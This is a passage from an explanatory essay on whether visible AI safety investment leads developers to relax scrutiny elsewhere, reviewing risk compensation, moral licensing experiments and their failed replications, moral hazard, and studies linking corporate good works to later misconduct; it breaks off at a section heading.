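# Does visible safety work make AI developers less careful elsewhere? Moral licensing and moral hazard in organizations

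## What does it mean for safety work to loosen scrutiny elsewhere?

Companies that develop advanced AI systems employ safety researchers, put filters and monitors around their models, and publish policies on how they will respond if a model proves dangerous. Visible safety investment is spending of this kind that outsiders or colleagues can see. Its purpose is to make particular models safer, but the worry is that managers and engineers in the same company who know about the safety work may relax their scrutiny of everything else. Scrutiny means the checking a company applies to its own decisions, including testing, product review, security review and the power to delay a launch.

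In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Psychologists have tested whether people feel free to behave worse just after showing themselves to be decent. Philip Trammell applied Peltzman's argument to AI laboratories in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. The method makes models more reliable, so he suggested that it may make some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous models than they otherwise would. He did not claim to know how large the effect was.

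### One invented company

A hypothetical developer with a popular chatbot opens a fifteen-person safety team in January. In March it publishes a framework for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and newspapers praise it. The developer also has a product review, in which staff from outside the product team check each new feature for privacy leaks, security holes and likely abuse. This review took twelve working days on average the year before, but by December it takes five. Among the features reviewed fastest are a memory for past conversations and a tool that reads the user's email, and the new framework covers neither.

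The claim is that what happened in January and March helped cause what happened in December. This could be true even if the safety team does excellent work and the company ends up safer overall. Suppose the team's work alone would cut serious incidents from 100 a year to 60, but lighter review adds 10 back, for a total of 70. The offset is the share of a safeguard's benefit that people undo by taking less care or increasing exposure, so here it is 10 out of 40, or a quarter. At 100 incidents the offset would be complete, and at 110 the company would have had fewer incidents without the team. Trammell allows for all of these outcomes.

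Exposure means how much risky activity takes place, such as the number of launches, users or autonomous agents. A company that increases its exposure can lose the benefit of a safeguard even if no one becomes careless. Trammell distinguishes crowding out, in which safety work by some people leads others to do less of it, from risk compensation, in which safety work leads a company to build or deploy more. Five-day reviews look like crowding out. If the developer also launched twice as many features that year, that would be risk compensation.

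### What safety teams, safeguards and frameworks do

"Safety team" is a loose label. Some members test models before release, using evaluations (set tests of, for example, whether a model can help someone break into a computer network) and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and look for ways to make the model misbehave. Others work on training methods or watch for abuse after launch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that some developers also have internal panels that deliberate on the design and review of new systems. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) go further in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommending a chief risk officer who reviews decisions to train or widely deploy a model and an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. Two teams with the same name can therefore differ in whether anyone on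 them can delay a launch, which is what matters most for scrutiny.

Safeguard layers are the barriers between a model and a harmful result. A developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, suspend abusive accounts, and confine an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect outside. Each of these barriers misses some cases, so developers combine them. Bengio and colleagues compare the practice to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together, since none of them stops every infection. If two independent filters each miss one attack in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. This assumes that adding the second filter doesn't make the first one worse. If the staff who maintain the first filter relax and let it miss three in ten, the pair will miss three in a hundred, which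 is three times the planned rate but still far fewer than a single filter would miss.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards or pauses. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, such as a promise to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework, in the version they summarised, called for safeguards at its "High" level and, at its "Critical" level, a halt to further development until safeguards met a matching standard. NVIDIA scored each model from one to five. The engineering team handled the paperwork for the lowest-scoring models itself, and decisions on higher-scoring models went further up the company, as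 far as an independent committee.

These frameworks are deliberately narrow. Most deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues observe that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less emphasis. A privacy flaw in an email tool would probably not trigger any action under most frameworks. It would have to be caught by ordinary product review, which is the "elsewhere" in this section's question.

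### Five explanations for the shorter reviews

Moral licensing means behaving less well after a good act than one would have behaved without it. *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* compares two ways psychologists think it could work. With moral credits, people feel that a good deed entitles them to a later lapse, which they still recognize as a lapse. With moral credentials, the good deed makes the later act no longer seem like a lapse. *Licensing via Credentials*, a replication of a 2001 experiment by Monin and Miller, illustrates credentials with an old observation about restaurants with dress codes. Staff who had already turned away a white couple for breaking the code were more likely to turn away a Black couple for the same reason, presumably because they felt sure that nobody could now call the decision prejudiced.

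Credentials should have the most effect when conduct is ambiguous, and a five-day review is highly ambiguous. An executive who has just funded a safety team can see such a review as the sensible judgement of a careful company. Onlookers may also judge the conduct less harshly. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* reviews earlier research in which people condemned a hit-and-run less when they knew that the driver had helped the homeless. Organizational licensing occurs when a company's good acts or safety offices loosen the conduct of its managers or staff in this way. Under a rival prediction, moral consistency, one good act makes further good acts more likely, so the reviews should have grown longer.

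Licensing should follow good acts that people can see. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found a stronger effect when others were watching, but this doesn't settle how well such experiments hold up or whether they apply to companies. Licensing should also spread to areas the good act never touched, such as the email tool. This second prediction is less certain because researchers still dispute whether moral credentials carry from one domain to another, and the replication team included that among its questions.

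Moral hazard means taking less care because another party will bear part of the loss, as when insured people take fewer precautions. Unlike moral licensing, it doesn't depend on a past good deed or on self-image. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) gives an example from software in which several AI agents work together. If the software can cheaply reverse an agent's mistakes, its developer may be tempted to relax how closely an agent's actions must match what the user intended, because that means fewer interruptions. The developer gets a smoother product, while others pay for the computing and infrastructure that constant reversals require and bear the wider risk they bring.

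Many harms from AI fall on people outside the company, which Bengio and colleagues call a market failure. But outsiders already bore these harms before the hypothetical developer opened its safety team, so the harms alone can't explain why reviews shortened afterwards. Moral hazard would explain the change only if the product manager became less exposed to the consequences of incidents. Perhaps the safety team now answers for incidents that used to be the product manager's responsibility, or its budget now covers the clean-up. If so, reviews should tighten again once those responsibilities return to the product manager.

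Reassurance leads people to check less because they think somebody else has dealt with the risk, even though they may still have as much to lose. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Hagel and Meeuwisse, which found that helmet mandates in youth ice hockey were associated with more aggressive play. Moral hazard does not fit a boy who plays rougher in a helmet because he feels protected, since he still bears his own injuries. When the evidence does not justify that feeling of protection, it is false assurance.

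Wei Dai extended this reasoning from single features to whole models in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025). Legible safety problems are those that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, and leaders are unlikely to release a model while those problems remain open. Solving them brings the release forward, which leaves less time for problems that the leaders never noticed. One commenter distrusted the form of the argument, since following it means withholding a plainly good thing for fear of how others will respond. That is a fair objection to the advice, but it doesn't affect the prediction that people will relax their scrutiny only where they believe they are protected.

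The company may also have been right to shorten its reviews. Reviewers have limited hours, and five days may be plenty if the safety team built automatic tests that do in an afternoon what once took a week, or if the old twelve days were mostly waiting in a queue. But a justified shift of effort should leave total risk no higher, and total risk includes exposure, such as the number of launches. If the new tests halve the chance of a serious fault in each launch, doubling the number of launches brings total risk back to its old level, and tripling it makes total risk 50% higher than before.

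Commercial pressure is the most ordinary candidate explanation for looser scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that competition has shifted the burden of proof inside AI companies, so that staff who urge caution must win the argument against staff who urge speed. Such pressure would shorten reviews even at a developer with no safety team.

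Each explanation should leave its own trace.

| Explanation | Why review loosens | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | Good acts make a later lapse feel excusable | Loosening follows visible good acts and spreads to unrelated areas |
| Moral hazard | Someone else will bear part of the loss | Loosening tracks who pays for harm, and reverses when the cost moves back |
| Reassurance | Staff believe that others have handled the risk | Loosening appears only where staff think they are covered |
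| Justified shift | Effort moves to where it prevents more harm | Total risk, counting exposure, is no higher |
| Commercial pressure | Delay costs customers or position | Review loosens with or without safety work |

### Why one case rarely separates them

The signs are clear on paper but hard to apply. At the invented developer, December's five-day reviews fit every row of the table. The email tool falls outside the framework, which points to licensing. But if the engineers wrongly assumed that the safety team had looked at it, the explanation would be reassurance. Competition is also possible, since a rival may have launched its own email tool in May. Measuring total risk might show whether the shift was justified, but serious incidents are rare, and Bengio and colleagues report that limited incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well current practices reduce risk.

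Motives can also mix within a single meeting. Hendrycks and colleagues tell an invented story in which a chief risk officer warns that the company's protections against misuse will not be strong enough for its next model. Some executives reply that existing procedures work well enough, which is reassurance. Another says that competitors have done much less, so the company is already going beyond what anyone could ask, which is close to licensing. The officer signs off, and even a full transcript would not show which remark persuaded them. Research on real developers has the same problem. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build products around AI agents, developers were less motivated to address risks that competed with product goals, raised costs or seemed to fall outside their responsibility. The first two reasons suggest commercial pressure, and the third suggests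 reassurance.

Thorough investigations don't always help either. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, official inquiries and scholars examined the decision to launch in great detail. Hendrycks and colleagues use the disaster to show that catastrophes happen even when competitive pressure is low, since the space race had largely faded by then. Barkett and colleagues use it to show the effect of production pressure, because the launch schedule had already slipped several times. They agree on most of the facts, and Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a culture bent on keeping up the pace of launches. They disagree about what counts as pressure, which is a useful warning that an organization without commercial rivals can still be in a hurry.

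Published cases are also a selected sample. Barkett and colleagues chose theirs for the quality of the records, and they say such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Investigators rarely examine companies that opened a safety team and kept spending twelve days on reviews, so they are unlikely to appear among the cases.

To tell whether safety work loosens scrutiny elsewhere, we would have to compare a company with the same company in the same year without the safety work, which we can't observe. Comparing it with itself a year earlier is unreliable because the market and the models have changed since. Comparing it with a developer that has no safety team is not much better, since companies that set one up may differ in size, in how capable their models are, or in how closely the public watches them. Growth alone could lead a company both to set up a safety team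 and to rush its other work.

The closest available comparison might be a company that gives a safety team to one division first. Suppose reviews in that division fall from twelve days to five, while reviews in a similar division without a team fall from twelve to seven. The team would then seem to explain only two of the seven days lost. But if licensing works through the company's good reputation, managers in the second division also loosen their scrutiny, and two days is an underestimate.

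A study may find no effect because there was little scrutiny to loosen. A commenter on Trammell's post pointed out that safety work can loosen only restraint that already exists, and doubted that AI developers were holding back much. Trammell agreed that in 2024 they mostly were not, but thought there was a good chance this would change as systems became more powerful and dangerous. Similarly, a developer whose product reviews already took a single afternoon had very little to cut, even if its new safety team changed people's attitudes.

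## Does doing good make people behave worse afterwards?

Psychologists have studied moral licensing mostly with students and online volunteers. Participants do something good, or just recall or imagine doing it, and a few minutes later get a chance to act unfairly or selfishly. A control group gets the same chance without this first step. If the first group behaves worse on average, experimenters count the difference as licensing. By 2017 reviewers could pool more than a hundred such experiments, and the average effect seemed reliable. Most large replications have found little or no effect, though licensing may still occur when other people are watching.

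### Three experiments at Princeton

Monin and Miller (2001) first studied sexism in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*. They approached about 200 Princeton undergraduates on campus with an anonymous two-page survey. On the first page, one group judged whether five statements such as "Most women are not really smart" were right or wrong. A second group judged the same statements with "some" in place of "most", which made them harder to reject. A third group saw no statements. Students in the "most" group rejected 4.15 statements on average, compared with 2.49 in the "some" group, so the "most" group had given themselves more evidence that they weren't sexist.

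On the second page, students imagined managing a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one gender better on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant that it suited men much better. The "most" group averaged 4.8, the "some" group 4.3 and the group without statements 4.5. Men accounted for the whole difference, since women averaged about 4.4 in all three groups. Monin and Miller suspected that the statements had insulted the women, some of whom complained about them. To check whether merely reading sexist statements had made the men more sexist, they had another 39 men rate how ambiguous the statements were, without agreeing or disagreeing. These men's later answers about the job did not shift.

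The second experiment replaced the statements with a hiring decision. Each of 132 students chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant clearly had the best degree and grades. For some students this applicant was a white woman or a Black man, and for the control group he was a white man. The other four were always white men. More than 83% of the students chose the strongest applicant. They then considered either the cement job or a post in a rural police force whose officers told racist jokes, and rated whether it suited one gender or ethnicity better. Students who had had the chance to hire a woman or a Black man favored a man or a white officer more strongly, with an average rating of 4.8 against 4.4 in the control group. This time men and women responded alike.

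Monin and Miller pointed out that choosing the best applicant reveals almost nothing about a person's prejudices, because rejecting her would have been foolish. They compared the students to organizations that advertise a few minority hires as proof of fairness. If the result held for companies, an AI developer would not need an especially good safety team to feel careful, and a small one might be enough.

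The third experiment tested whether credentials work only when the audience knows about them. Thirty students did the consulting and police tasks in one of three groups. One group chose a Black star applicant and then answered the police question for the same experimenter. Another made the same choice, but a second experimenter then came in with the police question as his own questionnaire, and the students believed he would never see their first answer. The control group chose a white star. The averages were 4.9 with one experimenter, 4.8 with two, and 4.2 for the control group. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials reassure people about themselves and do not serve only to impress an audience. But only nine students met two experimenters, which is very few for a conclusion that so much later work relied on.

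### Credits and credentials

Monin and Miller described moral credentials, where a good act changes how a later one looks. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, argued for something closer to moral credits, where a good act offsets a bad one. In their first experiment, according to Live Science's *Saints & Sinners Both Find Moral Balance*, nearly 50 students took part, and some of them wrote briefly about themselves. The experimenters gave students either flattering words to include, such as "caring" and "generous", unflattering ones, such as "greedy", "disloyal" and "selfish", or neutral ones, such as "book" and "keys". The students then said how much they would give to charity, and those with the flattering words offered one fifth as much as those with the unflattering ones. A second experiment traced the effect to a change in how participants saw themselves.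 A third found the same pattern in a decision about cooperating on an environmental problem.

Sachdeva and her colleagues explained this as a balance between people's sense of their own moral worth and the sacrifice that doing good requires. People stop making the sacrifice when their sense of worth is comfortably high, and make it again to restore that sense when something threatens it. Iliev told Live Science that nobody could function while putting all their time and money into doing good. In National Geographic's *Our moral thermostat*, Sachdeva suggested that good acts stop licensing worse behavior once they become habits, as recycling has for many people, because they no longer feel like a sacrifice. If so, a new safety team should loosen scrutiny more than one that has been there for years.

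The one-fifth figure is weaker evidence of licensing than it seems, because it compares the flattered students with students who had just called themselves greedy. The second group may have given extra to make up for it, which psychologists call moral cleansing. Only a comparison with students who used neutral words can isolate licensing. Across the literature, *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) found that the type of comparison group explained a good part of the variation in effect size between experiments.

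Moral credits should be able to excuse even a blatant lapse, whereas moral credentials should work only when the lapse is ambiguous, and perhaps only when it resembles the earlier good act. *Letting People Off the Hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) offers some support for this among onlookers. It found that people excused a blatant transgression only when it was of a different kind from the wrongdoer's earlier good deeds. A transgression of the same kind looked hypocritical. By that logic, a developer known for its safeguards against biological weapons would get little sympathy for a blatant failure of those safeguards, but might get some for a privacy scandal.

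The evidence for distinguishing moral credits from moral credentials is weaker for people's own conduct. Rotella and colleagues predicted that licensing would shrink when the later act was unambiguous, but their pooled data showed no such difference. This is some evidence against the credentials explanation, but it doesn't establish the credits explanation.

### How large is the effect?

A 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a Cohen's d of 0.31. Cohen's d lets researchers compare experiments of different designs. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals in a group vary. With a d of 0.31, if you drew one person at random from each group, the one who had done the good deed would behave worse about 59 times in 100. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch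 combined 106 studies and found almost the same effect, 0.32.

An effect of this size would matter if it were real, but small experiments are bad at detecting it. An experiment the size of Monin and Miller's second, with 132 students, would miss a true effect of 0.31 more than half the time. The main comparison in their third experiment involved only 21 students, and with so few people a difference has to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Such an experiment will therefore either find no significant effect or report one about three times too large. If journals print the significant results and researchers leave the rest unpublished, this publication bias makes the average published effect too large, and it can be well above zero even when the true effect is zero.

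Blanken and colleagues had already noticed that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. They had also tried to repeat Sachdeva's experiments with 801 participants. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) lists that attempt among the large studies that found no licensing. Another set of replications with 1,274 participants found none either. The largest replication, a joint project of many laboratories with 3,134 participants, did find the effect that Monin and Miller had reported, but with a d of 0.15, less than half the pooled estimate.

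Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch nevertheless thought their result was safe. They calculated that it would take 4,531 unpublished studies with no significant effect to make the overall result non-significant. Kuper and Bott explain that this calculation, known as the fail-safe N, is misleading because it assumes the missing studies have an average effect of zero. If the true effect is zero and the studies with positive results get published, the unpublished ones will average below zero, and far fewer of them are needed to cancel out the published ones.

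Kuper and Bott checked the data behind both meta-analyses and found coding errors. Three of Blanken and colleagues' own replication results were slightly in the opposite direction to licensing, but were coded as supporting it in both datasets. A paper on whether buying green products makes people cheat had labelled standard errors as standard deviations, so Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch recorded an effect above 3 instead of about 0.5. After Kuper and Bott fixed these errors and removed overlapping results, the remaining 76 effects averaged 0.27.

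That average did not account for publication bias, and two methods of correcting for it gave different estimates. PET-PEESE compares each study's effect with its precision. Without publication bias, small and large studies should scatter around the same value. If small studies show larger effects, the small ones that found little probably went unpublished, and extending the trend to a hypothetical study of perfect precision gives an estimate of the true effect. That estimate was -0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second method, a selection model, estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published and corrects for the difference, which gave an estimate of 0.18.

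Kuper and Bott suspected that the first figure was too low and the second too high. The selection model had done best in simulations, but the simulated data matched its assumptions exactly, which real data seldom do. Research on self-control offers some support for PET-PEESE. Almost 200 studies, with an average effect of 0.62, had once convinced psychologists that using self-control leaves people with less of it. PET-PEESE put the true effect near zero, and two large replication projects later found no effect.

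### Repeating the experiments

Collecting new data under rules that prevent selective reporting is a better test than correcting old data. Xiao and colleagues did this for Monin and Miller's hiring experiment in *Licensing via Credentials*, a registered report, whose plan reviewers assessed before the study was run. They recruited American participants online and kept 932 of them, about seven times as many as in the original. In the police scenario the effect was close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.08 depending on which participants they included. In the cement scenario the effect was sizeable but the opposite of licensing, between -0.38 and -0.50. People who had first had the chance to hire a woman were less inclined to favour a man afterwards.

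Researchers disagree about whether moral credentials carry over from one domain to another, for example from hiring a Black applicant to a question about gender. Xiao and colleagues found no evidence that credentials from the same domain had a different effect from credentials earned in another. But neither kind reliably led to worse behavior in their data, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

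The replication may have failed partly because of the original design. A reviewer of the replication plan at Peer Community In Registered Reports, a service that organizes such reviews, argued that the first choice in Monin and Miller's second experiment is not clearly moral and the second is not clearly immoral. Picking the best candidate is not a virtuous act, and a manager who says that a rough job would suit a man may be predicting how customers will behave. The reviewer wanted researchers to stop treating the experiment as evidence of anything. If the reviewer is right, the experiment supports licensing less than it seemed to, but its failure to replicate is also weaker evidence against licensing.

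In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues repeated a random selection of experiments, because a single experiment can represent a field poorly. Two researchers read each of 224 articles and kept the experiments that tried to induce licensing and could run online, about 110 studies from 53 papers. Twenty-two doctoral students in an open-science seminar at Berkeley then each repeated one drawn at random from this pool, and a second student checked the work. They fixed their methods and analyses in advance and used two and a half times the original number of participants. Some experiments tested more than one thing, so the project had 25 findings to compare.

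In the original studies, 73% of the findings showed licensing, 4% consistency and 24% nothing significant. Of the 25 findings in the replications, 8% showed licensing (two findings, one of them only marginal), 20% consistency and 72% nothing significant. The replications pointed in the same direction as the originals in 16 of 25 cases (64%). Chance alone would produce at least that much agreement about one time in nine, so even the direction of the original results gave little guidance. Donnelly and colleagues calculated that the typical original study had an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found.

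These results come from presentation slides, not a peer-reviewed article, so they deserve some caution. The team also acknowledged that the meaning of some materials had changed, since people may now react differently to statements about race written in 2011. The most serious limitation is that the team could use only experiments that work online, which excluded every study that needed people in the same room.

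### When one good act leads to another

Consistency did better than licensing in the audit, with five findings out of 25, all about charitable giving or the environment. Consistency is an old idea in psychology. People who see themselves do something generous may decide that they are generous and keep acting that way. In the foot-in-the-door technique, agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a bigger one. At an AI developer, an executive who approved a short safety test in spring might find it harder to refuse a long one in autumn.

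Ferguson and colleagues (2024) combined studies of what people do after good and bad acts. They found some licensing, but one good act reliably led to another only in foot-in-the-door studies with a charitable or helpful request, where the effect was 0.44. After bad acts, across 132 effects and 14,443 participants, people reliably made amends only when the experimenters measured something good, such as helping or giving. They concluded that existing theories do not readily explain this combination of results.

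Several researchers have tried to explain when good deeds lead to licensing and when they lead to consistency. Conway and Peetz (2012), in *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?*, found that people did less good after remembering their good deeds in concrete terms, but kept doing good after remembering them in abstract terms. Donnelly and colleagues list other proposals, including that deeds requiring little sacrifice lead to licensing while those requiring more encourage consistency, and that seeing a deed as progress towards a goal leads to licensing while seeing it as a commitment encourages consistency. Pasca and Moreno-Gata (2026), in *Not All Green Behaviors Are Equal*, report that efficiency practices reduce licensing while cutting back on consumption increases it.

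Some of these ideas apply easily to companies. A press release about safety costs little and a delayed launch costs a lot, so under the cost proposal the press release is the riskier of the two. But most of these ideas rest on the kind of experiment that the audit failed to reproduce. A theory about when an effect appears isn't worth much until someone can reliably produce the effect, which Donnelly and colleagues recommend doing first.

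### When other people are watching

Rotella had already failed to find the effect in an earlier study, Rotella and Barclay (2020), *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*. Two of the audit's five consistency findings came from repeating that study. One explanation for the failure is that online participants have nobody to impress. If licensing happens because a good deed earns goodwill from an audience, it should appear only when there is an audience.

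Rotella and colleagues (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, July 2025) registered this prediction before pooling 115 experiments. The effect (Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d adjusted for small samples) was 0.65 in experiments where others observed the participants and 0.13 where nobody did. After correction for publication bias, it was 0.51 for observed participants and -0.01 for unobserved ones. According to their Bayes factors, the data from observed participants were about nine times more likely if licensing was real than if it was not, and the data from unobserved participants were about nine times more likely if it was not.

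Xiao and colleagues and the Berkeley students ran everything online, so if online participants count as unobserved, Rotella and colleagues would expect their results to be near zero. An audience effect would also reconcile Kuper and Bott's figures with the early enthusiasm. If one experiment in three involved an audience, effects of 0.51 with an audience and -0.01 without one would average about 0.16, close to the higher of their two estimates. It does not explain why the cement scenario went so strongly the other way. Xiao and colleagues also did not find that a person's general concern for reputation affected how credentials worked, although a reputational account suggests it might.

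The comparison between observed and unobserved participants is also correlational. Experimenters chose whether to have an audience, and studies with one probably differ in other ways. They are more likely to be small, in-person laboratory studies of students, and they may use different tasks. Any of these differences could produce larger effects. Publication bias also tends to inflate small laboratory studies most, so if the correction removes only part of it, the estimate for the observed group will remain more inflated. The correction lowered that estimate only from 0.65 to 0.51, which could mean that the studies were sound or that the correction was too weak.

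It is also hard to decide what counts as being observed. Monin and Miller's students answered anonymously, in conditions the paper called private, but the researchers worried that the students were still trying to impress the experimenter who collected both sets of answers. They therefore added a condition with a second experimenter, so that one person saw the good act and another saw the questionable one, but nobody (as far as the students knew) saw both. Under a theory based on reputation, the good act should have been useless there, yet the nine students behaved as if it still counted. A reviewer could reasonably class them as observed or unobserved, depending on the rule.

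A cleaner test would randomly assign several hundred people to do the same two tasks with or without an audience, and separately vary whether the audience knows about the first task. Greene and Low (2014) moved toward this design in *Public integrity, private hypocrisy, and the moral licensing effect*, with an online survey about public and private settings. The Berkeley audit's replication of that paper was the one that found licensing with only marginal significance. Even Rotella and colleagues consider the evidence on private, self-directed motives inconclusive, which leaves some room for Monin and Miller's original view.

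If the pattern holds up, publicity would be the reason visible safety work makes developers less careful elsewhere, and safety work that nobody hears about should have very little effect. At the invented developer, the framework that newspapers praised in March should then have shortened reviews more than the team that opened in January, which had drawn no such attention. Researchers could test this by comparing review times after safety work that companies announced with review times after similar work that they kept internal.

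But the prediction depends on who sees the second act. Newspapers saw the framework but probably never learned that reviews had fallen from twelve days to five. If licensing requires the same audience for both acts, the audience that matters is the colleagues and board members who know about the safety team and also see how quickly features go through. A manager who wants to skip a test could remind them of the framework, which might persuade them. The laboratory experiments measured individuals over a few minutes, usually with nothing at stake, so we cannot use an effect of 0.51 to estimate how many days such a reminder would cut from a review. Field experiments on employees come closer to that setting.

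## Does a company's good record lead it to behave worse?

Many companies do good that the law doesn't require, such as giving to charity or offering flexible hours. Management researchers call this corporate social responsibility, and some suspect that it licenses worse conduct by a company's leaders or staff. Studies comparing companies have found signs of this, but they can't easily show that the good works caused the bad conduct. Experiments on paid workers can show cause, but the two research teams discussed below got opposite results.

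### Who would feel licensed?

Companies don't have consciences, so any moral licensing must happen in the people who work there. Suppose a manufacturer gives a million dollars to local schools and cuts its factory inspections a year later. If the chief executive decided both, the donation could have licensed the cut, much as a good deed might license a student in a laboratory experiment to behave worse. If a plant manager cut the inspections, the donation could have licensed him only if he knew about it and took some credit for it, even though he neither chose it nor paid for it. Or he may have run out of money for inspectors, and the company's record would look the same in all three cases.

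What other people know also matters, because licensing seemed to depend on an audience in the pooled experiments. Inside a company, that audience is colleagues and directors. A director who remembers the donation may lower her own standards and approve a cut she would otherwise have questioned. Lawyers, auditors and regulators may block a bad decision however entitled the manager feels, so an effect that is real in individuals could disappear before it changes what the company does. It could also grow if everybody in the meeting is proud of the same record.

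### Five good acts to one bad

In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) predicted that a company's good works would earn its chief executive moral credits, which he or she would then use up by treating employees, customers or communities less well. They studied 49 companies from the 2002 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, including IBM, Nike and Pepsi. They chose companies whose chief executives had at least ten press articles of about 1,000 words each written about them. They compared each company's responsible acts with its later irresponsible ones and considered how much the chief executive displayed his or her morality in public.

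Companies with more good acts on their record went on to have more bad ones. Sean Nealon, who described the study for the University of California, Riverside, where Wong taught, put the ratio at roughly five good acts to one bad. This is probably the slope of a line fitted to the 49 companies. If so, a company with ten more good acts than another would later have about two more bad ones on average, whether or not anyone was keeping count. The pattern was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image, as we would expect if licensing depends on having an audience.

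Nealon illustrated the finding with BP. In 2008 its chief executive, Tony Hayward, said that the company's safety record was among the best in the industry. In 2010 managers missed warning signs before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 people. BP was presumably not one of the 49 companies, since the Fortune 500 ranks American companies. The example also doesn't show whether anything Hayward said affected those managers.

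A finding like Ormiston and Wong's could easily arise without licensing. They looked at good acts that came before bad ones, but order alone doesn't show which caused which. Suppose a chemical company breaks pollution rules every year and gives to charity every year to repair its name. A study would count its donations in 2000 and violations in 2001 as licensing, although the violations are the reason for the donations. Companies do behave like this. *The dark side of CSR*, a working paper on companies' reports about their good works, cites evidence that price-fixing companies stepped up their good works around the time of antitrust investigations, and that their ratings stayed higher afterwards. The stronger result for chief executives who work hardest on a moral image also fits this explanation, since they may be the ones with the most to cover up.

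Company size creates a similar problem. A company with 300,000 employees will fund more charities and have more accidents and lawsuits than one with 5,000. Researchers can compare companies with similar revenue, but among 49 companies there are few close matches. Even companies with the same revenue, such as a bank and an oil company, can face very different risks.

The third weakness is the use of ratings to measure misconduct. *The dark side of CSR* lists Ormiston and Wong among the researchers who inferred misconduct from ratings of corporate responsibility, and objects that such ratings hardly capture how often companies misbehave or how badly. Ratings also depend on what analysts notice. A famous company that publicizes its good works attracts attention, so analysts may record more of its failings. Size and publicity would both produce a positive link between good acts and bad ones even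 if no chief executive felt licensed to misbehave.

### Good records and government fines

*The dark side of CSR* measures misconduct by penalties instead of ratings. It covers 931 American non-financial companies between 2002 and 2022 and counts each company's penalties of $5,000 or more in Violation Tracker, a database that draws on more than 50 federal agencies. Companies averaged about 2.5 such penalties a year. The study still uses ratings to measure the companies' good works, but each penalty records an action a regulator took.

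The paper is about assurance, which means that a company pays an accounting or consulting firm to check its responsibility report, roughly as auditors check its accounts. Anyone can publish a flattering report. Assurance costs money and makes the good record more believable, so the paper argues that it should license more than a report alone. Only about 10% of the yearly company records in the sample included it. The central equation, leaving out the control variables, is:

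ln(1 + penalties next year) = β₀ + β₁ · assured + β₂ · highly rated + β₃ · (assured × highly rated)

"Highly rated" means a rating above the median for the company's industry in that year. The estimates of β₁ and β₂ were negative, so assurance was associated with fewer later penalties among lower-rated companies, and a high rating was associated with fewer among companies without assurance. But β₃ was positive, which the paper interprets as licensing. If so, assurance is a good sign at lower-rated companies but a bad sign at those that already have an excellent record.

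A positive β₃ shows only that assurance is a worse sign for highly rated companies than for others. Whether highly rated companies with assurance have more penalties than those without it depends on β₁ and β₃ together. Suppose assurance went with 10% fewer penalties among lower-rated companies. If β₃ represented a 25% increase, highly rated companies with assurance would have about 12% more penalties than those without it. If β₃ represented a 5% increase, they would still have about 5% fewer.

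Timing is a bigger problem. Regulators often take years to investigate, so a fine in 2016 may be for something a company did in 2012, before it bought assurance in 2015. A company that expects an investigation also has a good reason to buy assurance. The paper tries to address such problems by matching similar companies and by comparing companies that start buying assurance with those that haven't. These methods help account for stable differences between companies, but not for companies buying assurance because they expect trouble.

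The pattern was stronger among companies that faced weak competition, and companies in more competitive industries had fewer penalties overall. If competition were the main cause of misconduct in this sample, we would expect the reverse. These results may not apply to AI, because the paper measured competition by how far a few companies dominate an industry, and a few AI developers can dominate theirs while competing hard with each other.

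The paper also reviews other studies of company reporting, which disagree with one another. Christensen (2016) found that American companies that published responsibility reports had less high-profile misconduct afterwards, and that assurance made no significant difference. Outside the United States, Du and Wu (2019) found less misconduct only where companies had bought assurance. Reitmaier and colleagues (2024) found more misconduct among companies that disclosed high-quality information. The paper also cites Millar and colleagues (2023), who found that taxi drivers with hybrid cars were more likely to overcharge their passengers. That study comes closer to licensing in one person, because drivers choose both the car and the fare, but drivers who buy hybrids may differ from other drivers in ways unrelated to feeling virtuous.

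### A donation and a typing job

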